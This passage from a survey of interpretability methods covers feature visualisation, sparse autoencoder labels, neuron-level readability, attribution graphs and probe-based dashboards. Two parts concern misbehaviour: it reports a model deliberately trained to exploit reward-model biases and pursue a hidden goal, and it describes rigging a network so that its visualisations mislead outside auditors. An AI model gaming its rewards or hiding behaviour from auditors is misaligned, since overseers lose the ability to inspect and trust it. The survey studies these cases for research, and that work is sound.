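A synthetic image can also show something entirely unrelated to what a unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows something else, such as a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimisation. It sends photographs to the feather unit and artificial images to the doughnut unit. Xin and colleagues used much the same method to hide discrimination from partial dependence plots.

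With one method, Geirhos and colleagues shuffled the visualisations of the entire last layer of Inception V1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a different network nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy.

Only someone who controls the model can do this, so it mainly matters to outside auditors. However, Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an unmodified network. They compared how its layers responded to photographs of a category, such as cats, and to the synthetic image for the same category. Through the first two thirds of the network, the responses to the synthetic cat were no more similar to those for real cats than the responses to photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The synthetic image therefore activates the final "cat" unit largely by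 a different route than photographs do.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved more generally that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing the inputs that give its highest and lowest values can't guarantee better predictions for other inputs. For example, two units that both reach their maximum of 10 on the same picture of a yellow taxi would have identical visualisations, even though a banana gives 9 in one and 0 in the other. This is a worst case, and people's 82% score shows that real units are more predictable. But that score came from photographs that gave extreme values, where this weakness would matter least. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations alongside real examples to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm those ideas.

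### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Software can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel, so displays for language models mostly show real passages. When researchers read the passages that activated individual neurons, many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a particular combination of neurons, called a direction.

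A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to recover those directions. Let x be the list of numbers in one layer of the language model as it processes one token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder computes:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one internal feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The list z is much longer than x. In one widely used autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model, x has 2,304 numbers and z has 16,384. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise the average of:

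‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity in z, so that only a few features are active for any token.

A small example shows what the second term does. Let x = (1.2, 1.6), and let the available directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly from 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or from 2 of the third, with a penalty of 2λ. Training favours using the third direction because the penalty is lower. But this preference for a short description comes from the autoencoder, and x alone doesn't show whether the language model treats it as one concept or two.

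In Anthropic's first large test, an autoencoder turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons.

### What a feature page shows

Neuronpedia, a public website, has individual pages for a great many features. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site prepares these pages for Gemma 2. It runs 36,864 passages of 128 tokens through the model and records each feature's activation on every token. Each page shows the passages with the strongest activations, with darker shading on the tokens that caused them, and samples from lower activation levels. A histogram shows how often the feature reaches each activation strength. A language model writes the label at the top of the page, such as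 "references to coffee", based on strongly activating passages.

Another language model can then grade the label. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the grader reads the label and 100 new passages. Fifty activate the feature at various strengths, and fifty are random passages that don't. The score is the share of passages that the grader sorts correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

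Labels can be wrong in two ways, and this score detects one much better than the other. Suppose the 15 passages that activate a feature most strongly all name a breed of dog, and its label is "dog breeds". The feature is active in 1,000 passages, of which 400 name a breed and the other 600 mention vets, kennels or other pets. Another 100 passages name a breed but don't activate the feature.

The label fits all of the top passages but only 40% of the passages that activate the feature. The grader's score would show this mismatch. About 20 of its 50 activating passages would name a breed, and it would classify those and nearly all of the random passages correctly, for a score of about 0.7. A reader could also find the mismatch by checking the samples from lower activation levels.

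The missed cases are much harder to see. The 100 breed passages that leave the feature inactive are scattered among almost 36,000 inactive passages. A random sample of 50 inactive passages would contain 0.14 of them on average. The page only shows passages that activate the feature, so readers have to type in their own examples to find such gaps. Li and colleagues built a tool that makes this easy, and used it to examine a feature related to heroic films. The feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules, so it didn't cover heroes in general. Twelve computer science students rated the tool highly, but the study did not measure whether their conclusions about features were correct.

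### Features that miss what they should cover

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature fails to activate on relevant text, without relying on a label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

Of the 10,000 features sampled from an autoencoder with about a million, 2,061 were common and stable enough to test. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Despite their excellent labels, these 82 features missed many of the cases a reader would expect them to cover.

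The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, people compared the originals with 62 new passages that had failed to activate a feature, without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of lower sensitivity is that a specialised feature can activate instead of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because a separate algebra feature does. Anyone using a feature labelled "harmful requests" as an alarm may therefore miss harmful requests that don't activate it.

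### The coffee feature and the coffin

Some labels misidentify the kind of thing a feature responds to. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to both "coffee shop" and "coffin", because it detects the letters "coff".

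The researchers then turned the feature down while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used other words, such as "casket". This suggests that the feature is coherent but its label is wrong, since a label about spelling would have predicted both results.

Another feature was labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it responded just as readily to a passage about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a sunset. This feature, too, seems to respond to a word, "exposure", rather than an idea. If a labelling model is shown mostly passages about coffee, or mostly passages about danger, nothing in them favours the narrower description.

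Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use features for safety. That standard is fair for a feature that triggers an automatic action, but too strict for one that only helps a researcher decide what to look at next.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE* (November 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues come closer to giving an error rate. They built a tool for checking labels and gave it to three interpretability researchers, who each spent about two hours on the features of one layer of Gemma 2. For each feature, the researchers saw explanations from three language models and 20 passages from across the feature's range of activations. They judged between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the remaining features,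 out of 16,384 in total.

Between 45% and 51% of the features counted as well explained under this method. Most of the others, between 43% and 46% of the total, fell into a category called noisy activation. The passages for these features have no coherent pattern for a label to describe, so better labels wouldn't help.

These percentages depend heavily on the classifier, which was not very good. Kim and colleagues checked it against 233 features that one of them had labelled carefully with help from a language model. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives every category equal weight. The experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier only between 0.23 and 0.29. It seems safe to conclude that noisy features are common, but not that they make up 45% of the total.

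The study gives clearer evidence against relying on automatic scores. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by those scores alone, they identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained.

One feature responded to all words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state". A second feature responded only to "state". Neither feature's page showed this exception on its own, so someone who saw only the first page would wrongly expect that feature to respond to "state".

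The order in which the experts read the explanations and passages also seemed to matter. One expert, who read the suggested explanations first, rejected "missing" for one feature after finding few matches in the passages. On a closer look, the expert found phrases that fitted, such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other judgements in a similar way, while the two who formed their own guess first did not have this problem. Three people are too few to prove anything, but a feature page that puts its label above the passages encourages the riskier order.

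### Autoencoders with random parts

Even an accurate label may describe a feature that the language model doesn't use. Korznikov and colleagues tested for this by training ordinary autoencoders and others with random parts, much as researchers randomise a network's weights to check its heatmaps. In the most successful of the partly random autoencoders, each feature's direction started out random and could move no more than about 37 degrees during training. If an autoencoder had to find the model's own concepts to score well, this restriction should have lowered the scores considerably.

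| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict activation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variation in the activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In a second experiment, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some used far more often than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the directions used most often.

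The first result is less damning than it looks in the table. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so moving up to 37 degrees leaves plenty of room for learning. The partly random autoencoders were also free to learn when each feature should be active. When the researchers fixed that part at random, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. So readable features don't appear without any training, but a high label score is poor evidence that a feature belongs to the model. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against autoencoders.

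*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a related test that randomised the language model instead. In several settings, autoencoders scored similarly whether or not the model had learned anything.

### What trained features can do

The best argument for trained features is that changing them often changes the model's output as you would expect from their labels. Ronge and colleagues found a second coffee feature, in layer 18, that matched its label. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more a sentence was about coffee. When they turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they turned it down, the model stopped mentioning coffee where it normally would. A feature for grief and regret made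 the model give sad answers to cheerful prompts. Anthropic had reported similar effects in its much larger Claude 3 Sonnet model, where some features also responded to the same concept in text and images.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a page of matching passages, because passages alone don't establish how a unit affects the output. They are still not conclusive. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive until the researchers intervened, so it didn't show how the model normally reached the answer. Ronge and colleagues also found that success depended on the layer, the feature and how much they amplified it.

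Simpler methods can also control a model better than autoencoder features do. In one benchmark, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between the model's activations in two languages scored 84.5, while the same approach with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

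Features are more clearly useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. An engineer who suspects a shortcut can test for it directly, but a list of labelled features may suggest one the engineer hadn't thought of. A wrong label then wastes some time. Stronger claims need better evidence for the label, which Lamsiyah and colleagues grade. The evidence is weak if the label rests only on selected passages, moderate if the label predicts activation on new passages, and stronger if it also survives deliberately difficult cases and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The word "coffin" is a difficult case for a coffee label.

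### Reading the neurons after all

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether language models need autoencoders to be readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published that October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. The most famous confusing neuron, in Inception V1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. If so, the neuron responded to one thing, and "cats and cars" was a bad label, much as "coffee" was for the "coff" feature.

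Cammarata also attributes hard-to-interpret neurons to the design of early networks. Almost none of the neurons in Inception V1's last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, between 99% and 100% were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

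Other work supports parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Researchers at Anthropic, whose 2023 work had helped turn the field away from neurons, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

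In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons partly by their top passages and automatic descriptions, which a feature page also shows. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with them worked about as well as trained methods. The descriptions were therefore good enough to find useful neurons, which is a more demanding test than whether they match more passages.

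A neuron is part of the model, so there is no doubt that it exists there, whereas an autoencoder's features are a second network's approximation of the model. A neuron's label can still be wrong, and the neuron can fail to respond to cases that a reader would expect it to cover.

Some doubt that the new findings change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

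The number of neurons is a further problem, even if every neuron turns out to be readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In one model, they switched off all but about 8% of the neurons in the parts they tested, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so someone trying to explain a single prediction would have far more neurons to read about in the largest model.

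## Attribution graphs of a language model's computation

An attribution graph shows which of a language model's internal units mattered for a single output and how they affected one another. Explaining an output requires this information as well as neuron labels, which describe what each unit responds to across many texts. Most of the graph's nodes are internal features, and its arrows show how strongly each node affected the next. The graph runs from the words of the prompt at the bottom to the model's next token at the top.

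Anthropic published the best-known version in March 2025. As an example in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer language model the name of an invented organisation and the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to a feature that promotes "DAG".

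### A readable stand-in for part of the model

Language models of this type have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token separately. Both read from and add to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream.

To make the MLPs readable, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the numbers it receives, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. It can therefore take the MLP's place in the calculation. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output at that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the features' activations aˡ and the predicted MLP output ŷˡ are:

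aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ

JumpReLU passes on numbers above a threshold and turns the rest into zero. As with an autoencoder, few features are active at once.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active for an average token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

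The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, so it can't explain much unless the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They measure the gap between the predicted and the real MLP output at every layer and token, and add it back as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others, to those from the original model's run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

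The match is exact only because the researchers add back whatever was missing, so it doesn't show that the two models reach the output in the same way. Both corrections also leave gaps in the graph. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can label it, so a reader who traces a path back to one has to stop there. Because attention is fixed, the graph can show that information moved from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that word. "National" has almost no effect in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by influencing attention.

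The cross-layer design also simplifies the graph. When a model repeats a step over several layers, a cross-layer transcoder can merge the repetitions into one feature. This shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. In one example, a graph made with ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in turn. The cross-layer graph was easier to read but left out this loop, which the original model may contain.

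### From arrows to a picture

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and each arrow is one term in it. The strength of the arrow from a source s to a target t is:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say D" feature has a weight of 0.5. The arrow between them then has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If another feature adds 1.5 and an error node subtracts 0.5, the total is 3, and "say D" has an activation of 3 if that is above its threshold.

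Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph. It ignores plus and minus signs, scales the arrows entering each node so that they add up to 1, and multiplies the values along each path. If "say D" supplies 60% of the input to the output "DAG", and "Digital" supplies half the input to "say D", the path is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct arrow worth 0.1 would bring the total influence of "Digital" to 0.4. If the matrix A holds all the scaled arrows, the influence of every node on every other is:

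B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. In the graph for another invented acronym, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236. Because the calculation ignores signs, a high influence score doesn't show whether a node promoted or suppressed the output.

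A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers label the features by hand, mostly from text examples, and combine those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. For example, three features in the acronym graph respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but researchers group them because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. Grouping discards whatever differences the researcher considers irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it, but no method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

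They do this work in an interactive interface, where clicking on a node shows its text examples and connections. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It reports that the raw graphs were not particularly useful without such an interface, and that learning to use the interface well takes time.

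### Testing a graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so its paths are only hypotheses about the original model. To test one, researchers change the activations of a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output respond as predicted. In the acronym example, they suppressed one group at a time by reversing its activations. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA".

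Lindsey and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the graph because it predicted a specific new answer, whereas almost any damage to a model can make its original answer less likely.

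Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs for 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of these effects was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which effects were large. Some of this agreement comes from the test's design, because the interventions keep attention fixed, as the graph does. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects are then "nearly forced" to match. The test is therefore informative mainly about indirect effects, such as when suppressing one feature weakens a second and thereby a third.

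One layer after a change, the internal states of the replacement and the original had shifted in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. The researchers also had some freedom in setting up the tests. They often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually picked the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

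Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

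### A quarter of prompts, a few hours each

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic reported that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Both figures come from the people who developed the method, so newcomers would probably succeed less often and take longer.

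Some failures follow from the gaps described above. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, on a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed little more than the "B" in the question leading to the "B" in the answer, because the model had selected the option through attention. In another case, a request to write malware had some of its letters scrambled, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

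A third problem is that the graphs leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer, what matters may be that the "can't answer" features were inactive, which a graph of active features won't show. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. An engineer with only the graph for a single invented answer would not have known to look for them.

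### Adding attention to the graph

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the attention gap. Each attention layer contains many heads, and each head computes a score for how strongly one token should draw on another. The score comes from multiplying the residual streams of the two tokens, x and y, through a fixed matrix W. If x is roughly a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and y a sum with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ, then:

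score = xᵀ W y ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the interface lists the largest pairs. It also shows how much each head contributed to each arrow, so a reader can trace an arrow to the heads that contributed to it and then to the features that directed those heads.

For the question about the war, the new display showed that the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the feature on 1945 and adding it to the wrong options. They still could not work out how the model had identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

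In another case, the graphs contradicted what the researchers expected. They asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and expected it to retrieve the banana's colour, then compare it with the one in the question. They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads responded when the fruit and the colour matched, and another when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

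For this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. As a result, the arrows that pass through MLPs are no longer terms in a simple sum, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt. The display also doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to the other tokens, which can matter as much as why it attended to one.

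### Public tools and automatic annotation

People outside Anthropic can make these graphs too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models such as Gemma 2 and an interface on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts feature pages. Users can generate a graph for their own prompt, label and group its nodes, share it, and test it by changing feature values. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) added free software for training cross-layer transcoders, with a simpler graph interface. They trained a transcoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight graphics processors. They evaluated the software's accuracy and speed, but not whether people could use the interface.

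These tools make graphs quick to produce but not to read. Three teams have therefore tried to automate the labelling and grouping.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules to label features. Their software records where each feature is most active in a few related sentences. On the Dallas prompt, one feature of Gemma 2 seems to respond to the word "is". On the other sentences, it is most active on various small words just before "capital", so the software labels it "Say (capital)".

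To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 US states, suppressed the features for each state and added those for Dallas, Texas or Austin. They counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups changed the answer to Austin. For comparison, they used a graph of the Dallas prompt that people had annotated on Neuronpedia.

| Dallas graph | Grouped by people | Grouped automatically |
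|---|---|---|
| Features in groups | 21 | 458 |
| Number of groups | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the influence from prompt to output that passes through the groups | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Successful swaps | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

Randomly chosen features never succeeded, so the labels pick out something relevant. But the 21 features that people had grouped worked almost as well as the 458, even though they account for less than a third of the influence, so a group of features can control an answer without explaining most of how the model produced it. The automatic method succeeded in 73% of swaps between all pairs of states and 78% between books, but only 42% between companies and 19% between paintings.

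Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model for all of the annotation. It describes each feature from five text examples, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. They tested it on 100 prompts that, like the one about Dallas, have an unstated intermediate step. For example, a prompt about the capital of the country containing Munich has Germany as its intermediate step. The system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 prompts. Suppressing these groups generally made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Annotation cost about 5 cents per graph, or 60 cents for larger ones.

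This is a good result on an easy case. The labelling model receives the prompt and the predicted answer, so it could infer the intermediate step without the features. It is instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions, and the interventions suggest that the groups were real. But only one of the 100 graphs had no features for the intermediate step, so the test can't show how often the system would label a step that wasn't there.

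*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by which words in the prompt activate them and which outputs they promote. A language model then describes each group, and a second model scores the description by using it to predict the group's behaviour. For eight groups in a Dallas graph, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's on inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favoured the language model, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts.

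The researchers set the number of groups to 64 by hand, and the rest of the run was automatic. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

### How the story becomes too neat

The published graphs mostly come from prompts on which the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are success cases and a biased sample. Researchers also select for clear results in smaller ways. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before each problem because the small model did much better with it, and they presented Haiku's graph because its patterns were clearer. In another well-known example, Haiku activates features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it starts the line of poetry that will end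 with one. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so a reader who sees only the rabbit poem may think the model always plans its rhymes.

Grouping features by hand simplifies the graph further. Haiku's Dallas graph has direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, which bypass the Texas features. The summary "Dallas, Texas, Austin" leaves these connections out. A group can also contain features that don't quite fit its name. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in the state, and one in the Michael Jordan group is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Including such features is reasonable if they play the expected part on this prompt, but a reader who sees only the group's name will think its members are more alike than they are.

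Nobody has measured how much of the output these simplified diagrams explain. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is about mathematics. The value of 0.30 for the Dallas graph on Neuronpedia suggests that the diagrams can explain well under half of the output.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust a group to fit the results. They could still have chosen groups that fitted the explanation they expected, and an intervention on a whole group can succeed even if some of its members do something else.

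Automatic grouping doesn't remove this bias, because people write the instructions. Patel and colleagues ask their labelling model for a "cohesive" graph and tell it to drop groups that have no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning. These instructions could hide any evidence that the model being studied reached its answer in a strange way.

Their own test on addition shows that labels can be tidy but uninformative. Of 1,885 groups from about 200 problems, only 12 had labels that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most labels named a digit or a number to output. Even so, a separate language model could pick out which of ten features belonged to a group 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On 15 graphs that people had annotated, automatic groups of similar size to the human ones scored 81% to 83% on the same measure, compared with 67% for the human groups. The addition result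 suggests that the higher scores reflect more uniform groups, not better explanations.

People also mislabel features involved in addition. One feature is for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but Ameisen and colleagues, who had looked only at text examples, thought it represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A feature labelled "harmful request" can't be checked on every possible input.

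### Case studies without user studies

There appears to be no controlled study of whether these graphs help engineers or researchers understand or debug a model. The evidence comes mainly from case studies by the people who build the tools. Lindsey and colleagues describe theirs as existence proofs, which show a mechanism operating in one model on certain prompts. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence that Haiku used an internal representation of the state when it answered that question. It doesn't show how often the model does this, or whether someone who studied the graph could predict the model's next mistake.

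In a case closer to practical debugging, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The graphs showed that features for these biases were active in every conversation. Suppressing them cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Lindsey and colleagues knew about this hidden goal from the start, so the case doesn't show that a graph would reveal a goal nobody suspected. They warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, and that finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

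The graphs may be more useful for suggesting ideas to test. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves, of which two seemed worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma 2 continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model had already begun to compute the name of a river.

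A fair test of the graphs would compare engineers who are given a graph with engineers who have the same few hours to try different prompts. The second group might well do better. In Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, practitioners without ready-made charts did better than those with them, although they took longer.

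## A dashboard of what a chatbot infers about its user

An attribution graph takes hours to read, so a display for people who just want advice from a chatbot has to be much simpler. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) put four bars beside the chat window to show the chatbot's apparent estimates of the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. The bars change as the conversation goes on, and the user can adjust them.

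Asking the chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, for these estimates doesn't work well. When the researchers asked it to guess a user's gender, it refused in 88% of conversations. They read the estimates from its activations instead.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without labels, a probe needs examples with known answers. Chen and colleagues lacked suitable chats with real users, so they used two language models to generate roughly 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a given attribute. For gender, for instance, they told the models to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender.

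They ran each conversation through LLaMa2Chat, added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the activations at the last word, which are 5,120 numbers per layer. If x is this list of numbers and θ is the probe's list of weights, the output of the "female" probe is:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … )

As before, σ converts the sum to a probability, p. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for conversations labelled female and low for the others. If there were only two activations, x = (1, −1), with weights (2, 1), the sum would be 1 and p would be 0.73, so the bar would show 73%.

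On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right between 94% and 98% of the time. The activations contain enough information to separate the labelled conversations, but the model may not use it. Suppose a user mentions a husband. The activations will reflect that word because the model has just read it, and a probe can learn from its training labels that the word usually goes with "female", even if the model never makes that connection. Accuracy rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

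In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that the invented conversations also mostly convey a user's attributes through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the stereotypes from that of the attribute. They trained probes only on introductions that either stated the attribute or gave no information about it. They then simulated users who never mentioned their race but asked about stereotypically Asian topics, such as food and hobbies. For Gemma 2, the probe predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. The stereotyped topics had moved the activations towards those produced when a user states their race, which supports the idea that the model forms some picture of the user. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1, where the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%.

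### Changing the bars

The dashboard's controls provide a better test of whether the model uses an attribute. When a user sets the gender bar to male, the software adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength N, to the activations:

x′ = x + N·v

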